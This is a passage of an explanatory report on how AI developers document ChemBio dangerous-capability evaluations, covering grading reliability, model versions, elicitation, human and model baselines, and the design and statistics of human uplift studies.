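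Anthropic cautioned that human grading made the test unreliable, but readers could not tell how unreliable, because its account of the test does not give the number of graders or how often they agreed, and does not mention blinding. If a second panel of graders would have changed one or two results, the drop from 18 to 17 is not meaningful, but the model is still clearly below the threshold. If the panel would have changed ten, even that conclusion is in doubt. The scoring rule is also slightly unclear, because the threshold counts ties with experts while the result refers to questions answered "better than experts".

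A simple percentage is not always enough to describe agreement. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers. If they marked at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that McCaslin and colleagues suggest, removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders agreed on 90% of answers when 82% agreement was expected by chance, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This is much less reassuring than 90%, because it means the graders achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

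If an autograder marked the answers, the report should name the underlying model and any modifications to it, describe the marking instructions, and state how many times the autograder marked each answer. It should also state whether anyone compared the autograder's marks with those of human experts and, if so, how well the two sets agreed. Full credit requires an example of the prompt, which the developer may redact.

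OpenAI used a version of its o1-preview model to mark o3's long answers on biological threats. It checked the autograder's agreement with "a trusted biosecurity expert", then adjusted the rubric and the autograder based on the expert's feedback. The card usefully identifies the autograder and the type of check, but it gives no agreement figure. Agreement with one expert is also weak evidence that the autograder marks accurately, and the autograder may agree more often with the expert who helped tune it than with other experts. A stronger check would use several experts and answers that were not used in the tuning.

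Another reason to identify the autograder is that it may favor related models. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which autograders recognized models from their own family and gave them higher marks. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 are closely related, so the risk applies here, although nothing in the card shows that it affected the scores. Changing a test's format can also make the grader's identity newly important. When OpenAI turned ProtocolQA into a written test, a person or an autograder had to judge the answers, but OpenAI's description of the test does not say which.

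### Which version of the model took the test

A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called snapshots or checkpoints, and often tests several of them. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which versions they used in each test, whether any was identical to the released model, and which safeguards were active. If the developer tested only earlier or alternative versions, full credit requires an estimate of how much their abilities differed from those of the released model. A brief description is enough, since no standard method exists. Without this information, readers may mistake the score of an unfinished model for that of the released one.

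In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states at the start of its findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot. It later says that several scores on the tests for CB-1, its novice threat, came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals had lowered the results. Anthropic does not identify these scores in the written results, so a reader cannot tell which version scored 58% on the VCT. Labeling each score with the snapshot that produced it would solve the problem.

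Some scores draw on more than one version of a model. On one long-form virology task, Anthropic reported the highest performance it had found across several snapshots of Claude 4. For Claude Sonnet 4, it also used a helpful-only version for a part of the task that the main model refused. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, and a footnote to the chart explains it. However, the resulting score may overstate what the released model could do even without refusals, and it is a poor comparison with another company's score for one fixed version.

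A helpful-only version can score lower than the final model, because the additional training that removes refusals can damage performance. On Anthropic's other long-form virology task, for example, the final Claude 4 models scored higher than their helpful-only variants.

For models that several companies host, the International Network adds the provider's name to the list. One host may allow shorter inputs than another or compress the model to save computing power, so the same model can perform differently on the two services.

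### What the testers did to get the best performance

Elicitation covers everything from the wording of the prompt to extra training, and model reports describe it vaguely more often than any other part of the setup. At a minimum, McCaslin and colleagues ask how testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, which tools it had, and whether they used scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. For full credit, a report must give much more detail, including example prompts where possible, limits on time or output, and the data used for any further training.

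Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the VCT with "10-shot" prompting, meaning the prompt included ten worked examples. Such examples can teach a model the format and standard of answer required, so a developer that gave none might report a lower score for an equally capable model. The report should state how many examples the prompt contained and whether testers tuned its wording on the same questions they used for scoring.

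**Tools.** Web access can raise a score by helping the model work through a problem, as it would help a real user, or by simply leading the model to the answer. OpenAI calls the second effect contamination and warns that it can inflate scores. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, browsing added seven points for the version of o3 that OpenAI planned to release and nothing for o4-mini. Anthropic reported that it ran LAB-Bench on Claude 4 without search or specialist biology software. Excluding these tools made the result a cleaner measure of the model's knowledge, but a less realistic measure of what someone with ordinary internet access could achieve.

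**Attempts.** A score may be the average over several attempts, the best of them, or the proportion of questions on which at least one attempt succeeded, known as pass@k for k attempts. If a model has probability p of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@5 of 83%. Unless the report states the number of attempts and how it combined them, readers could mistake that 83% for the success rate on a single attempt.

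Repeated attempts also made a large difference on the creative biology questions. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's mean score of 0.45 as its main result, but the score rose to 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. The company preferred the mean because an attacker would have no way to recognize the correct answers. This reasoning is convincing when answers are hard to verify, but less so for a computer task where the attacker could quickly see whether an attempt had worked, so the right measure depends on the threat model.

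Developers used different conventions in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table comparing what AI companies had disclosed, lists pass@5 for one developer's long virology tasks and "consensus@32" for another's multiple-choice biology questions. Consensus@32 usually means the answer that the model gave most often in 32 attempts. According to the institute, two companies had reported tests but mentioned neither tools nor repeated attempts, and three had reported no tests.

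The report should state the reasoning setting and the maximum output, because many models perform better with more time to reason, and a model that reaches its limit can appear to lack the knowledge to answer. For example, according to Anthropic, the software update that reversed the order of two Claude models on the VCT added support for the reasoning settings of newer models.

The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* shows how readers can use such details. In one test of RNA design, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Human participants had up to two or three hours. The reviewers could object to this setup only because Anthropic had published the limits. They compared the price of the tokens with researchers' wages and estimated that the people had received two to ten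 times more resources, though this estimate is rough because a token and an hour of expert work are hard to compare. They suspected that the model could have done better, and asked Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changed with it.

**Further training.** Testers sometimes train a model on similar tasks before testing it, since a capable attacker might do the same with an open-weight model. OpenAI wrote that for o3 it had tried custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", but readers can't tell from this which tests received which treatment. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a description of the training data because "custom fine-tuning" could mean anything from removing refusals to weeks of practice on virology problems.

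Some elicitation methods, especially ways around safeguards, are too sensitive to publish, but most details of the test setup are harmless. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts or the token limit.

### One example question

Readers can often learn more from one sample question than from a paragraph of description. Anthropic's 33-question test covers "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but its report contains no example. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that without one, readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or reason through a plan, or whether a good answer was a broad summary or precise technical instructions. A score of 17 out of 33 would be much more worrying if the model had to reason through a plan or give precise technical instructions.

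Neither dangerous content nor the risk of leaks into training data is a strong reason to withhold every question. McCaslin and colleagues accept a heavily redacted example as long as it still conveys how complex the task is, and publishing one question does little harm to a test of reasonable size. For full credit, the developer must also say whether the example is typical in difficulty and relevance. Otherwise, the developer could choose an unusually easy question to make a high score look harmless.

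### A completed setup record

Most of this information fits on one page. SecureBio's account of its GPT-5.5 tests is fairly close to complete for the VCT. It gives the number of questions, the exact checkpoint, the reasoning setting, the state of the content filters, the minimum number of runs and the number of refusals. For one set of agent tasks, it also names the scaffolding and the tools. It does not include the VCT prompt, a token limit or an example question.

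The record below is for an invented model, Larch 2, on an invented test, BenchFix. The last column shows which entries must match those in another report before readers can compare the scores directly.

| Field | Entry for Larch 2 | Must it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Novices with undergraduate science training who need help with laboratory work to make a known biological weapon | Only when comparing conclusions |
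| Agent class | Biological: viruses and bacteria. Chemical: not tested | Yes |
| Questions | 120 of the 200 in BenchFix 2.1, chosen at random | Yes |
| Format and scoring | Short written answers; one point each, no partial credit | Yes |
| Answer key | Two university biologists with doctorates wrote it; two others checked it and removed six disputed questions before release | Yes |
| Marking | Unmodified Quill 3 model; majority of three marks per answer. Three biologists, marking blind, checked a random 240 of 1,200 answers (kappa 0.82) | Yes, unless the graders demonstrably agree |
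| Model version | Final snapshot, identical to the released model; content filters off, no refusals | Versions may differ; safeguards and treatment of refusals must match |
| Prompt | Standard instructions and five worked examples; testers tuned the wording on the other 80 questions | No, if each team sought its model's best performance |
| Tools | None; no web access | Yes |
| Attempts | Ten per question; the score is the mean | Yes |
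| Limits | 20,000 tokens per answer; highest reasoning setting; temperature (randomness of answers) 1.0 | No, but large differences weaken the comparison |
| Further training | None for this test | No, but large differences weaken the comparison |
| Example question | "A student copies DNA from several samples. The control tube, which should contain no DNA, also gives a positive result. What is the likely cause, and what should the student do?" Typical difficulty; no redactions | No |

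The fields marked "yes" define the task and the scale. If two evaluations differ in any of these fields, their scores measure different things. Tools are included because web access can turn a test of reasoning into a test of searching.

Prompts, limits and further training are harder to classify, because good testers may adapt them to each model. Each score is then the best result a team obtained, which depends partly on how hard the team tried. To attribute a difference in scores to the models, readers need evidence that the teams made similar efforts, or a chart showing that each score had stopped rising as the testers raised the limits.

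The VCT scores from spring 2025 show how to apply the record. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used the single-answer format and an early version of the questions, so a reader could then compare their attempts, tools and safeguards. Anthropic used the multiple-response format, so its score for Claude Opus 4 should not appear on the same chart.

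## What should a test score be compared with?

Even with a complete record of the setup, a reader needs a comparison point to judge whether a score is worrying. Suppose a model scored 50% on each of the four tests that OpenAI uses for the novice threat. It would exceed OpenAI's reference score on two of them (31% and 36.4%) and fall short on the other two (54% and 80%). The main candidates for comparison are human experts, novices, earlier models, rival models and a threshold chosen by a panel of experts.

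### Human experts

ChemBio benchmarks usually compare a model's score with that of experts. If a model scores well below specialists on a sound test, the developer has reason to conclude that it lacks the ability being tested. Human performance is also a more stable baseline than the best available model, which changes every few months.

The best-known expert baseline is for the VCT, which has 322 questions. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts, whose mean score was 22.1%. In the multiple-response format, one mistake on a question means no credit for it, so experts can score low even if they judge most statements correctly. If every question had five independent statements, a score of 22.1% would mean judging about 74% of the statements correctly.

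Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds from these experts' scores. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' mean. OpenAI uses 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile, rounded up from the 78th (30.8%). A model that scored 25% would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Both choices are reasonable, since the mean represents a typical specialist and the 80th percentile a good one. But a high percentile depends on very few people. About seven of the 36 virologists would score above the 80th percentile. For TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about unpublished laboratory procedures, OpenAI tested 12 scientists, so its threshold of 36.4% depends on the best two or three.

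OpenAI's 80% line is a group of experts' combined score on a test of hands-on knowledge. OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question and marked those answers as if one person had given them. A group usually scores higher this way than its members do individually, because the majority outvotes individual mistakes. A model could therefore score below 80% and still outscore every expert who took part.

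A comparison with experts also measures the model, not the person using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often outscored novices using them. A model could also beat experts by using shortcuts in the test, without understanding the biology. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that simple features such as sequence length are enough to solve some tests based on genetic sequences. It cites a model's score of 43.8% on troubleshooting, against 22.1% for experts, and advises reading such gaps with the benchmark's limits in mind.

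### What a human baseline must disclose

"Above expert level" means little unless readers know who the experts were and how hard they tried. If participants had too little time, poor pay or questions outside their field, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

At a minimum, McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of participants, their fields and qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. Full credit also requires:

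- how the developer recruited them, and any bias this may have introduced;
- how it motivated them, for example with pay or bonuses;
- how long they spent on a typical question;
- the uncertainty in their scores;
- any differences from the model's test, such as experts answering only questions in their own specialty.

Many of these items draw on 2025 guidance from Wei and colleagues. They recommend choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. They also warn that developers sometimes give people a shortened test to save money, which makes their scores less comparable with the model's. In many cases, the time limit should reflect the conditions a real attacker would face.

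The table applies the list to OpenAI's account of the VCT baseline and to a more detailed one. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested biologists on three computer tasks that combine molecular biology with programming, such as writing code for a laboratory robot.

| Detail | VCT, as OpenAI reports it | ABC-Bench, as Liu and colleagues report it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 | 9 to 13 per task |
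| Field | Virology | Molecular biology, computational biology or similar; at least one year of molecular biology and two of Python |
| Recruitment | Not stated | Eligibility rules, with résumé checks |
| Time | Not stated | Up to five hours per task |
| Tools | Not stated | No AI; staff reviewed screenshots and compared answers with models' answers |
| Pay | Not stated | $200 per finished task |
| Scores | Mean 22.1%, 78th percentile 30.8%; no margin of error | Means of 33%, 22% and 20%, with margins of error |
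| Differences from the model's test | Not stated | Staff corrected simple syntax errors in people's code |

Some of the missing VCT details are published in other documents. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. SecureBio adds that experts often answer only some of the questions on its tests. Letting experts stay within their specialty is fair to them, but their mean score and the model's may then cover different questions. It is better to compare each expert with the model on the questions that the expert answered. Zhang and colleagues cite such a comparison from the original VCT paper, in which the leading model beat 94% of the virologists even within their own sub-areas.

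The fuller ABC-Bench account lets readers find weaknesses in the baseline. All the models that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, but the participants spent 175 hours in total, close to five hours per submission, so the time limit probably held some of them back. The pay came to about $40 an hour for people with doctorates or equivalent experience, and it depended on finishing a task, not on doing it well. Some of the participants' errors were programming errors that a biologist working with a software engineer might have avoided. Better-paid experts with more time could have narrowed the models' lead.

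Such detail seems to be rare in AI testing generally. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on image-and-text benchmarks outside the ChemBio field. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

McCaslin and colleagues expect developers to omit a human baseline mainly because testing people is too expensive, unsafe or legally difficult, or because earlier models already scored far above experts. For full credit, a developer without a human baseline must also describe the main uncertainties of the comparison point it uses instead.

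### Novices

For the novice threat, the most relevant comparison is with what novices can do without the model. Expert scores are an indirect substitute, because the concern is whether a novice could reach something like expert level. Novices are easier to recruit than virologists, but their low scores are very easy to beat. A model can outscore people who know almost no biology and still be too unreliable to help them. Novice scores are most useful in uplift studies, which include a control group.

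Having both baselines on the same test is better still. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their tests, and novices with AI access beat the experts on three. This comparison is more informative about the threat than either group's score alone. Readers still need both groups' time limits, because the experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for their longest tasks.

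### Earlier models and the Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Comparing a model with its predecessor takes little work and is often very precise, because the developer can run the same test on both with the same software. It shows how much has changed, but not whether either model is dangerous.

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six ChemBio tests only with those of other Gemini models. It did somewhat better than its predecessors on each test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* redrew the report's chart with published expert scores, which showed that the model was at roughly expert level or above. It scored higher than the experts on three tests, and the differences on the other three were small enough that they could be due to chance. The expert scores came from three papers that were already public, so Google DeepMind could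 have included them with very little work.

One of the added scores is a poor match because the experts took the VCT in the harder multiple-response format, while Gemini took the single-answer version. The experts averaged 40% on the single-answer version, so the line for that test should probably be nearly twice as high.

### Rival models

A comparison with a rival model can show marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Reflection made such a comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), testing whether an early version of its Beam model helped novices with a biological planning task more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The 20 participants did not know which model they were using, and a specialist graded their plans. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection warns that a single submission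 could substantially change a group's average.

Marginal risk matters for a release decision, especially if people can already download an equally capable model. But two models can be equally helpful because both are dangerous. A non-significant difference among 20 people is also weak evidence that the models are equal, because a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

McCaslin and colleagues let developers of less advanced models use a higher-scoring frontier model as the comparison point. This comparison was more reassuring in early 2025, when the leading models were mostly still below the novice threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic now treat their strongest models as if they had passed that threshold, so scoring lower than those models no longer shows that a model is below it. To show that, a developer would have to compare its model with one already assessed and found to be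 below the threshold.

### Thresholds from expert panels

A panel can decide directly what score would be worrying, and can set that threshold above human performance. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which eight biosecurity experts use a modified Delphi process. Members of a Delphi panel typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's views and then revise their answers. After three rounds, the experts in the example agree that a score of 45 to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning.

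OpenAI uses a simpler version for three of its new tests for the Critical threshold. It set a cutoff score for each test by combining internal discussion with a survey of 14 outside experts. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, for example, the cutoff is 0.60, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI describes these cutoffs as preliminary and difficult to set. It doesn't report the range of the experts' answers. If half of them had said 0.40 and half 0.80, a cutoff of 0.60 would match none of their answers. The experts are also guessing to some extent, because no one has observed how a given score translates into real danger. Publishing the range would at least show how much they disagreed.

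### After models pass the experts

Expert baselines are becoming less useful because models now beat them easily. Anthropic writes that Claude went from below the expert baseline on the VCT to comfortably above it within a year. SecureBio found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on three of its four question-and-answer tests. On the fourth, the model outscored all but one expert, who had answered only two questions.

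Once a model reaches the 100th percentile of experts, later models can't rank any higher. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT and SecureBio later recorded 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but both get the same percentile because they outscored every expert. The expert baseline still shows that a model has passed human level on this kind of question, but not how far the risk has grown since then.

Reports from 2026 use several replacements, one of which is a stronger group of people. For a test of RNA design, Anthropic compares its models with 57 participants from what it calls the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. It uses two thresholds, the 75th percentile and the top participant's score. Claude Mythos 5.1 passed the first on both parts of the task. One of its eight attempts at the prediction part also beat the top participant, but Anthropic's rule uses the mean, so one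 high score isn't enough. In another version of the test, models could study reports from earlier attempts. Anthropic rightly left the human scores off the chart for that version because the participants had no such help. However, this baseline will also stop being useful once a model beats the top participant on average.

Another replacement is a described standard of expertise. The top rating on Anthropic's red-teaming scale represents a world-leading expert, and no reviewer has yet given it to a model. This standard leaves room for models to improve, but each reviewer has to imagine the expert. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these exercises, and that the decision about novel weapons depends too heavily on their subjective ratings.

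Some tests use software as the baseline. OpenAI compared models' DNA designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, and set the threshold at a 90% win rate. Astra's designs won 11.27% of the time. A free program is a sensible minimum baseline because an attacker could use it anyway, and its performance stays the same from one report to the next. But beating it shows only that the model is better than that program at one narrow task.

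Several of the newest tests have no reference point for danger. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory project that would take weeks in real life, for which the company has no indicative threshold yet. In another test, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experimental results will support. The real results show whether the model was right, but not how well a good scientist would have done. OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to probe the model for new threat ideas, and published their overall verdict that it was weak at this. Admitting that a threshold is missing is better than inventing one, but it still leaves readers with nothing to compare the score with.

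### The ratchet

Without a useful human baseline, the easiest comparison is with the previous model. Anthropic's threshold for the VCT is still 22.1%, but Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so the company mainly compares the result with those of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which comparing each model with an increasingly capable one hides a worrying absolute level of capability.

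Small gains between successive models can add up to a large one. Suppose a model scores 40% and each of its next six successors gains three points. The developer could truthfully call each change small, yet the last model would score 58%. Real reports already make successive comparisons of this kind. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a test of refusals, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in this area. It then said that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would likely match or exceed Opus 4.7.

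How much this matters depends on what the developer concludes. If the earlier model already has strong safeguards, showing that the new one is at least as capable is a sound reason to keep them. The risk arises when the earlier model was below a threshold and the developer argues that the new one is only slightly better. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons relies partly on this second argument, that the model does not significantly improve on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. Anthropic also describes those weaknesses, so readers can judge them without reference to the earlier model, which makes the argument much stronger than a comparison of scores alone. But Mythos 5 was itself a close call, so even a modest gain deserves attention.

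A fixed reference point would keep the baseline from rising with each new model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes measuring risk against an attacker's chance of success before generative AI was available. That chance is very hard to estimate for biology. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that their modern base rate is effectively zero, so nobody can check the estimates against real cases. The estimates have to come from specialists' judgments about each stage of an attack. Several organizations have collected such judgments, but no one has published a set that covers every stage, uses an explicit baseline and has been validated across companies.

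In the meantime, a simpler option is for developers to keep the human baseline and one old model on every chart, and to report the total change since the last full assessment as well as the change since the last release. In the invented example, readers would then see a gain of 18 points instead of only three.

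## How should a study of human uplift be reported?

An uplift study doesn't need a separate baseline, because its control group provides one. Unlike a benchmark, it also tests whether a novice can use the model's help. A model may be able to solve a laboratory problem, but a novice still has to ask the right question, recognize a wrong answer and carry out the advice.

Even so, nobody can convert the participants' improvement directly into a probability of attack. NTI (2026), a security nonprofit that convenes a working group on comparing biological evaluations, distinguishes between human uplift, model capability, and the effectiveness of safeguards. It notes that no evaluation of any of the three measures biological risk directly.

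### How an uplift study works

The fullest public example is a 2025 laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether AI models helped novices with the skills that people use to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 adults from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment stops the most able or motivated people from choosing the same group, though small groups can still differ by chance.

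The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This is realistic, since an attacker could also switch between models, but it means the result doesn't show the effect of any one company's model.

Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

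Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome, which was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Staff who didn't know a participant's group checked each sample against a fixed criterion, such as the percentage of cells still alive. The main analysis compared everyone in the two original groups, including people who left early. If the analysis excluded them and the weakest participants in the AI group gave up, that group's success rate would rise even though nobody had done better.

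In a cheaper design, participants write a plan and experts grade it, but no one learns whether the plan would have worked. For an appendix to STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies, and many of them considered this design a highly dubious substitute for a realistic threat. Laboratory tasks have gaps too, because researchers must choose between following a whole process loosely and studying a few steps closely. Hong and colleagues did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project.

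### What the control group can use

Readers can't interpret an uplift result unless they know what the control group could use. Suppose 12 of 60 people using a new AI model succeed at a laboratory task. The table compares this result with those of three hypothetical control groups.

| Control group's tools | Control successes | Gain with the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet as it was in 2023 | 6 of 60 (10%) | 10 points | 2.0 |
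| Today's internet, including AI answers in search engines | 9 of 60 (15%) | 5 points | 1.3 |
| An older AI model and the internet | 11 of 60 (18%) | 2 points | 1.1 |

The new model is equally helpful in every row. The 2023 control measures roughly what AI has added in total since then. The control with today's internet measures what the model adds for someone who would otherwise not open a chatbot. The control with an older model measures only what the new release adds, so a series of such studies would be open to the same ratcheting as comparisons of benchmark scores. Reflection's 20-person comparison of its Beam model with Kimi K3 was close to this last kind, although Kimi K3 is a rival's model.

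McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of its control condition as "2023 level online resources". Such a control is getting harder to arrange because search engines now place AI-written answers among their results and many web pages contain AI-written text. Participants can also consult a chatbot at home and bring the advice back the next day.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones, and blocked AI tools for the control group on both the devices and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants still reported using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues, whose 57 novices answered biology questions and did programming tasks on computers, relied more on instructions. They had control participants search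 through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, and logged the use of models on their own platform, but they could not rule out that people used AI elsewhere.

Leakage into the control group usually makes a model look less helpful than it is. In the first row of the table, suppose a fifth of the control group secretly used the new model and did as well as the AI group. The expected control success rate would rise from 10% to 12%, and the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.7. A developer that reports little uplift therefore has a particular duty to show that its control group did not use the model.

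However, almost nobody in late 2026 uses the internet without any AI, as a perfectly clean control group would. A developer deciding how much danger a release adds should probably compare it with the tools people can use today, including AI. Estimating how much AI has raised the risk overall requires a control group that has the internet but no AI. Few developers could afford to run both comparisons. Whichever they choose, they should give the dates of the study and list the tools they blocked, because "internet only" will mean something different a year later.

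Materials that both groups receive can also affect the result. In one virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that describes the underlying method. The control group averaged 58% and the AI group 53%, although the AI group did better on the other seven sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that the paper already contained the help participants would otherwise have needed from the model.

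### One result, several headlines

Even when the control is fixed, researchers can express the same uplift in several ways. In the first row of the invented example, 6 of 60 people succeeded without the model and 12 of 60 with it. The table gives three measures of that difference. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval | Possible headline |
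|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 20% − 10% | 10 percentage points | −3 to 23 | "AI helps one more novice in ten" |
| Risk ratio | 20% ÷ 10% | 2.0 | 0.8 to 5.0 | "AI doubles novices' success" |
| Odds ratio | (12 ÷ 48) ÷ (6 ÷ 54) | 2.25 | 0.8 to 6.5 | "AI raises the odds of success by 125%" |

A fourth headline, "No significant uplift from AI", would be just as accurate, because all three intervals include the value for no effect (0 for the difference and 1 for the ratios). But the data are also compatible with a fivefold increase in success, so the study can't show whether AI helps. If the model raised success from 10% to 20%, a study with 60 people in each group would find a significant difference only about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of finding one, it would need about 200 people in each group.

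The odds ratio is the easiest of the three to misread. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare and much larger when it is common. A rise from 50% to 75% is a risk ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 3. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than the control group, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4 and a gain of 12 percentage points. The uplift is large on any of these measures, but most readers would take that wording to mean that accuracy had more than quadrupled.

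Ratios also don't show how common success was. Increases from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% are both doublings, but the first adds one success per hundred people and the second adds forty. For graded plans, a ratio depends partly on the marking scheme. Suppose the control group averages 25 marks out of 100 and the AI group averages 50, a ratio of 2.0. If the graders removed ten marks that everyone had earned for trivial steps, the averages would be 15 and 40, and the ratio would rise to 2.7. A report should therefore give each group's results as well as the comparison. For a pass-or-fail task, the numbers of successes and participants in each group are enough to calculate every measure in the table.

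### What the main studies found

The early studies asked people to plan or research biological attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two from early 2024. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models from summer 2023, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested.

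Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. They were also weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed, since a study with 15 teams could easily miss a real effect. The designs of these studies are also easy to confuse. Gupta and colleagues list OpenAI's study as a randomized trial in their comparison table, but in their text they describe the company's evaluation as having no control group or randomization.

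Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 had larger consequences. Zhang and colleagues write that the uplift it found contributed to Anthropic's decision to give the model a stricter safety designation. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Gupta and colleagues report uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios presumably compare average marks for the plans, so a ratio of 2.53 does not mean that 2.53 times as many people could have obtained a weapon. In groups this small, each person's mark makes up a tenth or more of the average, and one unusually good plan could shift the ratio noticeably. Adding safeguards on such thin evidence is defensible because the company could not rule out the danger, but it would not be defensible to remove safeguards because ten people had shown no uplift.

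The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger than earlier laboratory studies, which had involved at most ten people. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control group. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no sign of uplift on its main outcome, but it could not rule out that AI access doubled or halved the success rate.

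Other results from the same trial tended to favor the AI users. More AI users than controls succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance in the full groups, but was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

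These results deserve less weight than the main outcome. The researchers devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and an analysis limited to participants with good attendance no longer compares the groups that random assignment created. Still, the results are reasonably consistent. The best reading is that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help and that a very large effect is unlikely.

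*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. It suggests that the help went no further partly because many people chose the wrong DNA fragments or assembly method. The original analysis had recorded 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as requesting the right fragments, and only 12 made the correct product, so the problem had looked like manual skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people with a workable approach, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

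That percentage is probably too high for novices in general, since the 29 who chose correctly may also have been the more capable ones. The more important finding is that the models often gave bad advice on a problem that people could solve at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a trial with current models could well find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence that today's models are safe. The reanalysis was possible only because the original researchers had kept detailed records of what each person asked, read and did.

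The largest study by number of participants comes from Amazon. Gupta and colleagues tested an unnamed pre-release model with 527 participants across all four kinds of weapon. One group wrote plans with the model and another without it. A third group planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second, so that the researchers could separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

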